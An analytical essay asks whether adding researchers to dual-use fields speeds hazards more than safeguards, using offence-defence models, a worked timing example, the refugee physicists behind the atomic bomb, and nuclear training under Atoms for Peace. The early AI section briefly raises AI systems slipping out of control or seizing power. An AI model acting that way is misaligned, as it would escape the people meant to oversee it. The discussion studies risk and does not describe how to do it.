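# Does Adding Talent to a Dual-Use Field Speed Up Its Hazards More Than Its Safeguards?

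## What the question means and how it can be tested

A dual-use field is one whose knowledge, tools or skills can be used both to protect and to harm. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), nuclear physics was the classic example in American policy because its results had both civilian and military applications. In the early 2000s the term spread to biology, where almost any research could qualify. A US government advisory board therefore defined a narrower class, "dual use research of concern", for work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. Cryptography, software security and artificial intelligence (AI) are dual-use in the broader sense.

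Several of these fields have gone through an influx, a large rise in the number of capable researchers over a few years. Newcomers can advance a hazard, which is a capacity to cause serious harm by weapon, attack, accident or loss of control. They can also advance a safeguard, which is anything that makes such harm less likely or less severe, such as a vaccine, a software patch or an inspection treaty. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "safeguard" more narrowly, for measures that keep an AI system from causing harm.) Newcomers often advance both because of spillovers, in which a result produced for one side also advances the other. Programmes that recruit people into AI safety research rest on the expectation that safeguards will gain more than hazards, and past influxes are the main evidence on whether such expectations hold.

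### Attack and defence

In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. Many apartment blocks, offices and hotels use master-key locks. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cite the case because the researcher himself saw no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. A dishonest tenant could use the method at once, while the landlord had to replace the locks and do without a master key. Defenders usually fare better with software flaws, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. At the other extreme, some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, and knowing more about how to make such a virus does little to protect the people it would infect.

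The difference lies in the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) expresses this as the ratio D/A, where D is what the defender invests and A is the least an attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is one third.

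The figure may change when both sides grow. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, which an attacker can go round. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasion and of the search for undiscovered software flaws, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker at first, because there are more gaps to exploit. Past a certain level it helps the defender, who can begin to cover every gap. An influx of talent that enlarged both sides by the same proportion could therefore still favour one of them, depending on how complete the defence already was. These models are idealised, though, and the turning point in any real field is hard to locate.

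*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the phrase "offense-defense balance" for the extent of damage, vulnerability to coercion, and efficiency. A single verdict on which side a technology favours is therefore probably not much use. It makes more sense to compare a particular hazard with a particular safeguard.

### Capability and safety

AI researchers more often draw a different line, between capability research, which makes AI systems more able in general, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Carlsmith, in an essay series on the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), describes each developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build safely. The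 task is to keep the frontier inside the range. This applies even without an attacker, because a system could slip out of control even if everyone involved meant well.

The contrast between safety and capability overlaps with the one between defence and attack, but the two can classify the same work differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its operator wants is less likely to seize power on its own account but more useful to an operator who wants to seize it. They think robustness, control methods and good governance could ease this trade-off. Still, a safety researcher may be helping attackers. An advance in capability can also help defenders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that a system that finds software flaws could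 strengthen defenders as well as intruders. Attack against defence is the natural comparison for weapons, pathogens and software, but for AI one has to keep track of both contrasts.

### Four quantities

To judge whether an influx did more for the hazard or for the safeguard, one needs to know:

1. how the newcomers divided between the two sides;
2. how much each of them added;
3. how much of the work spilled over;
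4. how long each side took to deliver.

The division is hard to establish because people who enter a field do not always add to its total output. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's 2012 summary of research by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* found that Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive, and more of them moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. The total output of the mathematicians already there shrank and the Soviet contribution made up for the loss, so a head count of the immigrants would have badly overstated what American mathematics gained.

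Each additional person also tends to contribute less as a field grows. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains this by comparing research with manufacturing. A factory with twice as much of every input can make twice as many goods, but twice as many researchers may simply do the same work twice, and a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades* discusses Chu and Evans's analysis of 90 million scientific reports, which found that progress in large fields does not keep pace with the volume of research and that new work has more trouble displacing old. Since the hazard and safeguard sides often differ greatly in size, one more person may contribute much more to one than to the other. The smaller side usually gains more, but not always.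 For example, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

In a 1955 article discussed in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could hold back a dangerous technology while letting the rest proceed. He wrote that the parts of technology and science were too intertwined, and that efforts to wall off secret military research from open science had succeeded for perhaps half a decade. Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, describes a later example from biology. Australian researchers looking for a contraceptive to control mice unexpectedly made a lethal mousepox virus, and their published result showed how someone might construct a new and highly virulent pathogen. Even purely defensive work can spill over, since, as Shevlane and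 Dafoe point out, an attacker can learn from the design of a detection system how to avoid detection. The amount of spillover varies a lot, as does the number of people able to use it.

Timing matters because a safeguard that arrives after the hazard leaves people exposed in between. *Differential technology development* (2022) therefore proposes delaying or halting technologies that increase risk where possible, and bringing forward those that reduce it. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace of development.

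### A worked example

Suppose 900 people are advancing a hazard that needs 9,000 person-years of work, and 100 people are building a safeguard that needs 1,200. If output rises in proportion to head count, the hazard arrives in year 10 and the safeguard in year 12, leaving two years without protection.

Now 100 newcomers arrive and split evenly between the two sides. The hazard side grows to 950 people and finishes in about year 9.5, while the safeguard side grows to 150 and finishes in year 8. The newcomers bring the hazard forward by about six months but still do good, because the safeguard now comes first. Adding 50 people enlarges the safeguard side by 50 percent and the hazard side by less than 6 percent. Even if only 30 of the 100 joined the safeguard side, the safeguard would arrive just before the hazard.

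Spillover does not easily overturn this result. Even if every year of safeguard work also supplied half a year of progress on the hazard, the hazard would arrive in year 8.8, about nine months after the safeguard. Diminishing returns affect the result more. Suppose the starting dates stay the same but progress grows with the square root of head count, so that a side must quadruple its staff to double its speed. With the same even split, the hazard then arrives in year 9.7, just before the safeguard in year 9.8.

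The result reverses if the safeguard takes 12 calendar years no matter how many people work on it. The hazard still arrives in year 9.5, so the same influx widens the gap from 2 to 2.5 years.

| Situation | Hazard arrives | Safeguard arrives | Safeguard is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the influx | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years late |
| 100 newcomers, split evenly | Year 9.5 | Year 8 | 1.5 years early |
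| Same split, square-root returns | Year 9.7 | Year 9.8 | About three weeks late |
| Same split, safeguard needs 12 years regardless | Year 9.5 | Year 12 | 2.5 years late |

In every row after the first, the ratio of hazard workers to safeguard workers has improved from 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so a better ratio is not enough to settle the question. If the safeguard takes 12 years however many people work on it, the gap would stay at two years even if all 100 newcomers worked on safeguards, and each newcomer who worked on hazards instead would widen it.

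Most real safeguards fall somewhere between full flexibility and a fixed delay. A vaccine trial has to wait to see who falls ill. Laws and institutions take time to build, which is one reason *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives for scaling up a risky technology slowly. In Trammell's example, a factory tries to double its productivity. Engineers must find, install and test improvements over several rounds, so no number of extra engineers could finish the job in ten minutes. Hazards have sequential steps too, and a weapon that needs a decade of testing is also hard to hurry. Formal models can let both sides vary at once, and under one set of assumptions in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), safety knowledge depends only on calendar time.

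In AI, the speed at which hazards develop may also affect the speed at which safeguards develop. Some safety research needs the latest systems, either to study or to use as tools, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if capabilities advance twice as fast, each generation of systems is available for that research for half as long. The worked example leaves out this effect, and including it would make a faster hazard more harmful.

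### Reading the historical record

In the example, anyone can compute the dates with and without the 100 newcomers. In a real case, we can observe only what happened with the influx, and we have to estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened without it. A weapon might have arrived anyway a few years later, in which case the newcomers account only for the years gained. Shevlane and Dafoe list ways an attacker could get knowledge that a researcher withholds: discovering it independently, getting it from other attackers, or reading it when somebody else publishes it. They reject the last of these as an excuse for publishing, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Similarly, any single recruit may be replaceable by the next applicant, but the effect of an influx has to be judged against a world in which the whole group stayed away.

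The record is also lopsided, because a harm that a safeguard prevented leaves no trace, or at most a quiet year with many possible explanations. Between 2005 and 2012, the US advisory board on biosecurity reviewed just six manuscripts of dual-use concern. Some people took the low number to mean that there was no significant problem, while others thought dangerous papers were going unnoticed. The National Academies could not determine which view was right, because nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors rejected or altered over dual-use concerns. Hazards can stay hidden too. Harris recounts that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, partly inside apparently civilian laboratories, and that reports from defectors began to emerge only in the late 1980s.

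Relying on famous cases would also bias the answer, because the best-known cases are the ones that went badly. A survey of them would almost automatically show that talent speeds up hazards. Governments also recruit scientists when they already want a weapon. The scientists and the weapon then appear together partly because one decision produced both, so the correlation overstates the effect of recruitment. Protective influxes have the opposite problem, because money for defence tends to follow an attack or a scare, which can make the defenders seem to have arrived with the danger.

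A partial remedy is to choose cases by their inputs, regardless of outcome. In each of the nine cases here, many researchers entered a field or, in one part of one case, left it. Four cases come from nuclear science and biology: the refugee physicists of the 1930s and 1940s, foreign scientists who trained in peaceful nuclear technology, the Soviet biological weapons workforce before and after 1991, and American biodefence after 2001. Two come from computing: the university cryptographers who entered the field from 1976 and the people who search for software flaws. Three come from AI and cover the growth of AI research and of companies whose founders worried about AI, the training programmes for AI safety, and AI systems themselves as a new supply of researchers. Nine cases are too few for statistics, and the list still omits influxes that nobody documented.

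## Refugee physicists and the atomic bomb, 1933–1946

In April 1933, two months after Hitler became chancellor, the German government dismissed civil servants who had a Jewish grandparent or whose politics it distrusted. Most university professors were civil servants, and further decrees extended the rule to their junior colleagues. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) cites an early count of 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934 among 7,266 university researchers, or about 15 percent. Exemptions for war veterans and long-serving staff ended in 1935, and the dismissals reached Austria after Germany annexed it in 1938.

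Physics lost about as many people as other subjects, but the physicists it lost were unusually influential. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, calculates that German and Austrian universities dismissed 15.0 percent of their physicists between 1933 and 1940. Before 1933, those physicists had written 23.8 percent of the physics papers in top journals and received 64 percent of the citations.

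Most of the displaced physicists left Germany. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) followed 129 physicists from a 1936 list of displaced scholars and found where 126 of them went first. Britain took 36 and the United States 30. Many of the British posts were temporary, and the United States eventually took the largest share.

Far fewer refugees came from Italy and Hungary than from Germany. Brinson, in *Imperial College and the Refugees from Nazism*, cites a 1939 British register of displaced academics in all subjects, which listed 1,370 from Germany, 194 from Italy and 14 from Hungary. Enrico Fermi left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, and he reached New York in January 1939. The Hungarians Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner lost their positions in Berlin in 1933, so they belong to the German exodus.

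It is hard to say how many refugees worked on the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History lists 39 refugees "involved with the Manhattan Project", the American programme that built it. But the list includes Fermi's wife and two children, as well as Albert Einstein, who had no post in the project.

### What the dismissals did to research

The dismissals come close to a natural experiment, because the government chose people by ancestry and politics rather than by their departments' performance. Waldinger compared science departments that lost up to 60 percent of their staff with others that lost nobody, using data for seven years between 1926 and 1980. He made the same kind of comparison for departments damaged by Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly four times the effect of losing 10 percent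 of its facilities. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while those that had lost people were still behind in 1980.

Waldinger estimates that the affected departments published 9,576 fewer papers in top journals than they otherwise would have, a loss of about a third. The dismissed scientists wrote only 1,181 such papers over the period. Much of the remaining loss came from weaker appointments in later years, especially in departments that had lost their best people.

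The 2009 study found no sign that scientists who stayed behind became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department. Losing a co-author did make them less productive. In physics, losing one of average quality cut a researcher's output by about 13 percent.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examined the effects in the receiving country, using chemistry, where patents are a fairly good record of new work. It compared American patenting in 60 technology classes where émigré chemists were active with 106 classes where only other German chemists had patents. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes. The émigrés might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway, so the study also predicted their fields from what the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, which gave an increase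 of 71 percent. Allowing for each class's earlier trend reduced the estimates more than any other check.

Most of the increase came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American inventors already working in these fields did not become more productive. The American mathematicians who fared worse after the Soviet emigration may have been competing for a fixed number of jobs and journal pages, whereas American chemistry evidently had room to expand.

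Moser and colleagues could not do the same for the bomb physicists, because their work was often secret and rarely patented. If physics resembled chemistry, the refugees' main effect would have been to bring other people into the field. This fits the events of 1939 to 1942, when a few refugees persuaded two governments to take the bomb seriously.

### From the memorandum to the bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and he saw the danger immediately. In 1939 he drafted a letter for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt, who set up a uranium committee that did very little.

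The British effort moved faster, thanks to two refugees at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. As enemy aliens they could not join the secret work on radar, which left them free to think about uranium. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need far less material than physicists had assumed. Fakley, in *The British Mission*, calls their memorandum the turning point, because Britain had been shifting resources from fission research to more promising defence work. The government then formed the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists that concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

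The American uranium committee hardly reacted to these findings. Mark Oliphant, the Australian head of the Birmingham department, flew to the United States in August 1941 and bypassed the committee by taking the memorandum to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. In November, an American scientific review with access to the British reports reached similar conclusions, and Roosevelt ordered a full programme.

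Refugees later filled many of the senior scientific positions. Fermi and Szilard designed the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Wigner led the design of the much larger production reactors. Hans Bethe, whom the University of Tübingen had dismissed in 1933, headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Peierls led a group within it. Six of the 19 members of the British Mission at Los Alamos became group heads, and four of those six were émigrés.

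The refugees could supply ideas, confidence and some leadership, but the United States had to supply nearly everything else. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, puts the project's cost at more than $2 billion and its peak workforces at nearly 75,000 at the Oak Ridge site and almost 51,000 at Hanford. Allowing for turnover, roughly half a million people worked on the bomb before August 1945.

### Safeguards from the same people

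Some of the same scientists also tried to limit the danger, beginning before anyone had a bomb programme.

| Effort | Began | Position at the end of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | March 1940 | Destroyed two cities in August 1945 |
| Secrecy about fission | 1935 | Failed in 1939, largely worked from mid-1940 |
| Health physics | 1942 | An established profession |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | Government had rejected its advice |
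| Civilian control | Autumn 1945 | American law in force |
| International control | Autumn 1945 | No agreement |

**Secrecy.** Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that they received the idea coolly. They thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, which was true at the time, and secrecy went against their idea of science. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard tried again in January 1939, after the discovery of fission.

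By mid-March the Columbia group around Fermi and Szilard had found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted the plan would work. It then depended on Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, who had just published the same finding.

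Joliot refused, and the secrecy campaign failed when it might have delayed everyone's work. His team doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published. They had also read a mistaken press report that an American group had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to approach their governments, which then started official research programmes.

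Efforts to keep fission research secret were more successful in 1940. Szilard withheld his paper on reactors, and the Columbia group withheld a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for building one. In June, two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium. Protests against the publication helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a voluntary censorship committee, which within weeks controlled American publication on fission. Germany was overrunning France at the time, and this had changed many minds about secrecy.

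Weart suggests that the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly rejected carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart's suggestion probably overstates the effect of secrecy, because the German army seems to have learned in 1941 that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and decided that purer carbon would cost too much. Secrecy also kept the result from Britain, an ally, where reactor researchers chose heavy water too. The secrecy was itself a clue to American work on a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

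The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) called for squads to measure radiation after an attack and for research on how much radiation a person could safely receive. Health physics, the profession that took up such questions, began in 1942 in the Chicago laboratory's health division, where physicists set exposure limits, designed instruments and monitored workers. Most of its founders were not refugees. Ernest Wollan and Karl Morgan came from cosmic-ray research and Herbert Parker from hospital physics.

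This safeguard developed alongside its hazard, largely because the project could not run without it. It was incomplete, and two Los Alamos physicists died after radiation accidents in 1945 and 1946. It protected a very large workforce, but not the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it remains useful wherever people handle radioactive material.

**The Franck Report.** James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had resigned his chair at Göttingen in 1933, chaired a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory. Szilard and another refugee, Eugene Rabinowitch, were members. Their report of 11 June 1945 argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chances of an international agreement. The report proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place.

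Five days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Fermi, advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, eight weeks after the report. More authors would not have helped, because the government made the decision. An earlier report might have had a better chance of influencing it, but the Chicago scientists had time to think about such matters mainly because their part of the work was nearly finished.

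**Civilian and international control.** After the war, scientists lobbied Congress against leaving atomic energy to the army, and they succeeded when the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian commission. But the Act also stopped the United States from sharing technical information with other countries, including Britain. Lee argues that this exclusion pushed Britain towards building its own bomb, which it formally decided to do in January 1947. Attempts at international control failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan. Inspection of civilian nuclear programmes had to wait for the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957.

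### If the refugees had stayed away

The refugees probably affected when the bomb was built, but it would almost certainly have been built without them. The basic discoveries were public by the spring of 1939, and that June a German physicist published an article on practical uses of nuclear energy, including explosives.

Lee concludes that the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb without British help, but questions whether it would have had a working weapon by August 1945. According to Fakley, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also thought the Americans could have managed without the British. Both judgements concern Britain's contribution, not that of refugees who had gone to America, such as Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Bethe. Losing those refugees as well would presumably have made the delay longer.

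The refugees' early persuasion was probably harder to replace than their later work. Los Alamos could have found other group leaders with some delay, but the American programme had made almost no progress in the nearly two years before the British reports arrived. Without that persuasion, a delay of a year seems plausible, though nobody can calculate it. Even a six-month delay might have meant that the war with Japan ended, by invasion, blockade or surrender, before the bomb was ready.

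**Germany's loss.** Germany kept Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission with Fritz Strassmann, and Werner Heisenberg. Its official research began in 1939, before Britain had the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The citation figures therefore do not show that Germany expelled the people who could have built its bomb. The losses also varied by university, with Göttingen losing 40 percent of its physicists and Heidelberg none.

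Organisation and priorities explain more of Germany's failure to build a bomb. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and reduced its involvement. Research continued in small, competing groups with a tiny fraction of the American budget. A German army report from that February gave a roughly correct estimate of how much material a bomb needed, so the officials had not simply missed the possibility. Few historians now believe that the physicists deliberately held back. Allied attacks on the heavy-water plant in Norway further damaged a project that was already small.

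If Germany had kept the physicists it dismissed, it might have had a better reactor programme and a more persuasive case for building a bomb. It would still have needed to build an enormous new industry under air attack. The comparison is also somewhat unrealistic, because a Germany that kept its Jewish scientists would have had a very different government.

**The spread to the Soviet Union.** Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined Peierls's uranium research in 1941 and soon began passing information to Soviet intelligence. He continued from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design. Only weeks earlier, American intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Historians often say that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The programme also had able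 physicists of its own, and it still had to find uranium and build factories. Theodore Hall, an American-born physicist at Los Alamos, also passed on information about the same design, so without Fuchs the Soviet Union would have lost detail and confirmation but perhaps not much time.

Some of the knowledge spread openly. The British scientists went home with experience that, in Fakley's account, greatly helped their country's weapons programme. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

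### The bomb as a defence against Germany

The refugees would have objected to counting the bomb only as a hazard. Frisch and Peierls thought no practical shelter could protect people from it, and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. They wanted production to start even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb, and thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill many civilians. On this view, a bomb that came after Germany's would have been useless as a safeguard, and the refugees did good by hurrying.

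This was a strong argument given what they knew in 1940. Fission was a German discovery, Germany controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, and many of the refugees had first-hand experience of the regime. Wrongly assuming that Germany had no bomb programme could have been catastrophic, while the opposite mistake seemed to cost mainly money. But Germany never built a bomb, so the Allied bomb never served to deter one.

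The argument also depended on what would happen if the German threat passed. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found evidence that Germany was far behind in developing a bomb. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues describe how Groves and other officials played down such signs and work continued at the same pace after the threat had gone. The Soviet Union replaced Germany as the reason for building the bomb.

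Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British Mission because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and by the end of the year he was on his way back to Britain. People usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. His departure had no visible effect on its timetable. He later worked on the medical uses of radiation and helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament.

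## Training foreign scientists in peaceful nuclear technology

A 1946 American law restricted the sharing of nuclear information, but by the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and smaller countries were building nuclear institutes. That December, President Eisenhower proposed a different policy to the United Nations that became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries with nuclear technology would train foreign scientists and supply equipment, and in return the recipients would keep to peaceful uses and accept inspections. Hymans (2011) notes in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that Eisenhower himself gave the failure of secrecy as a reason for the change.

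The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on both parts of the bargain, promoting nuclear technology and inspecting its use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended the bargain to most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, and the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Specialists call these inspections "safeguards", which is much narrower than the word's general meaning.

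Between 1958 and 2006 the IAEA provided more than 12,570 person-years of training, or about 250 a year. The United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers also ran their own programmes. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the IAEA's fellowships for study abroad at about 1,600 a year. Much of the IAEA's help had little to do with reactors, including projects it paid for to eradicate tsetse flies, control disease and breed better crops.

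### The statistical dispute

The best-known case against Atoms for Peace is Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Training scientists raised the odds, as did supplying reactors.

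An earlier version of the analysis, in Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, used Cox regression, which follows each country that has not yet started a weapons programme and estimates how much each factor raises or lowers its chance of starting one in a given year. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann explains the link by arguing that the help leaves behind people who know nuclear science and a bureaucracy to employ them, which lowers the cost of attempting a bomb.

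The main reason for doubt also comes from the dissertation, which found that countries already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, while countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. A country's interest in weapons may therefore be a cause of the assistance as well as a result of it. Suppliers also favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and such countries often had their own reasons to want a bomb. Fuhrmann accounted for security threats, but no statistical measure captures everything a government fears, or what it privately intends before it starts a programme.

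Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied IAEA projects since 1972. They found a substantial and statistically significant link between seeking weapons and receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining and enriching uranium to handling spent fuel. The result is plausible because some fuel-cycle skills can also be used to produce material for bombs, while a course on insect control teaches nothing comparable. But reverse causation may be a bigger problem here, because a government that wants a bomb has most reason to ask for this kind of help. In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA to assist with a heavy-water reactor near Arak, which it said would make medical isotopes. The United States and other members feared that the reactor would make plutonium for weapons, and the agency refused.

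Two other political scientists reached different results. Philipp Bleek used hazard models, which include Cox regression, and found no support for Fuhrmann's claim or for a narrower one by Matthew Kroenig, who blamed only sensitive assistance such as technology for extracting plutonium. In some of Bleek's models, countries that received civilian help were significantly *less* likely to acquire weapons. According to Hymans, Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and suspected a third factor. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result in *Stop Helping Me* and was readier to accept it, partly because many recipients were too badly organised to absorb the help.

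A negative correlation can also be misleading. Suppliers tend to cut off a country that seems close to a bomb, and a government with a secret programme may avoid foreign partners who could notice it. Either behaviour would make assistance look safer than it was.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) compared countries with and without a nuclear energy programme, meaning a power reactor in operation or under construction. Twenty-eight countries had such a programme and never sought nuclear weapons up to 2009. Of the 17 countries that did seek them after 1954, ten had an energy programme at some point during the attempt. Only five had one before the attempt began, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor. In year-by-year data for 1954 to 2000, the difference between countries with and without energy programmes in their likelihood of starting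 a weapons programme was not statistically significant. Among countries that had started one, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* points out that the annual probability of starting a weapons programme was more than twice as high in countries with nuclear energy programmes as in those without. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few cases, it could have arisen by chance, or because countries rich enough for reactors could also afford to attempt a bomb. Energy programmes may also have made attempts more likely. The absolute risk was small in any case. There were 17 attempts in half a century, so a typical country's chance of starting one in any year was well under 1 percent.

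Classification matters a good deal in a sample this small. Miller counts Yugoslavia among the countries that never sought weapons, although its president, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb project in 1974. More importantly, having a power reactor is a poor proxy for training. Iraq, Libya and Israel sought weapons without one, which weakens the link between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but all three had received other kinds of foreign nuclear help.

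Fuhrmann and Miller could therefore both be right. Power stations made a country dependent on foreign suppliers and drew inspectors' attention, but a few dozen engineers who had learned to handle plutonium abroad had neither effect. The evidence that assistance raised the risk of proliferation is strongest for fuel-cycle assistance to countries that felt threatened. Training in general probably raised that risk in some countries and lowered it in others.

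### Scientists who returned and scientists who left

A nuclear programme needs some tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and personal contact rather than from documents. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example from Iran, where many of the centrifuges for enriching uranium became unbalanced and disintegrated. Technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and a drop of sweat is enough to destroy a machine that spins at 60,000 revolutions per minute or more. Iranian engineers eventually found the cause themselves, after losing a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work, but anyone who had worked in a centrifuge plant could have warned them.

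Carrigan argues that successful weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own people abroad, often under the heading of nuclear energy, and brought them home. In the 1950s, South Africa had scientists who understood the theory but had never run a nuclear programme. Some went to Europe. Others went to the United States under Atoms for Peace, and five future heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. The training was mostly limited to peaceful technology, but South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, which it dismantled in the early 1990s.

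The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan also learned abroad and returned, but he was a spy who took centrifuge technology from his employers in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Hymans thinks his employers could have stopped him early by following their existing security rules.

Carrigan's pattern is drawn from countries that built nuclear weapons or came close. Many other countries also sent scientists abroad, so foreign training alone cannot explain which ones succeeded. South Africa had colonial ties to Western laboratories and might have found the training elsewhere, perhaps more slowly.

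Yugoslavia is a useful comparison because it received almost everything that critics of Atoms for Peace worry about. Hymans lists three research reactors, laboratory equipment for extracting plutonium, and Norwegian instruction in how to use it. During the 1950s, 440 Yugoslav scientists received specialised training abroad. In 1966, staff at the main institute, in Vinča near Belgrade, extracted their first small quantities of plutonium. But by the 1970s the programme was in no condition to build a bomb.

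Hymans explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's scheme, in which members of a failing organisation can stay loyal, complain ("voice") or leave ("exit"). Foreign contacts gave scientists more to lose by staying loyal, since secret weapons work cannot be published and does nothing for an international reputation. These contacts also made it safer to complain and easier to leave.

Most of the 440 came back, but many of the most talented did not. Senior people left as well. Of the seven men who had led one of the three main institutes during the programme's first decade, six had resigned by 1961 and four had left the country. The seventh did both in 1964. A French delegation that visited Vinča in 1968 reported that a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad.

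The physicist Ivan Supek stayed and objected. He had founded the institute in Zagreb and steered it towards theory to keep its scientists out of weapons work. When the government ordered it to design a reactor that could produce plutonium, the work did not get far. Supek cultivated his reputation abroad so that the head of the secret police, who also ran the nuclear commission, would struggle to get rid of him. He lost the directorship in 1958 but continued to oppose the government's plans from the commission's scientific council until 1962.

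Tito gave the order to build a bomb a few weeks after India's nuclear test of May 1974. Ivo Slaus, then acting director in Zagreb, thought the order was a bluff or a fantasy, and within a month he left for a research post at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The project continued until 1987 but achieved almost nothing.

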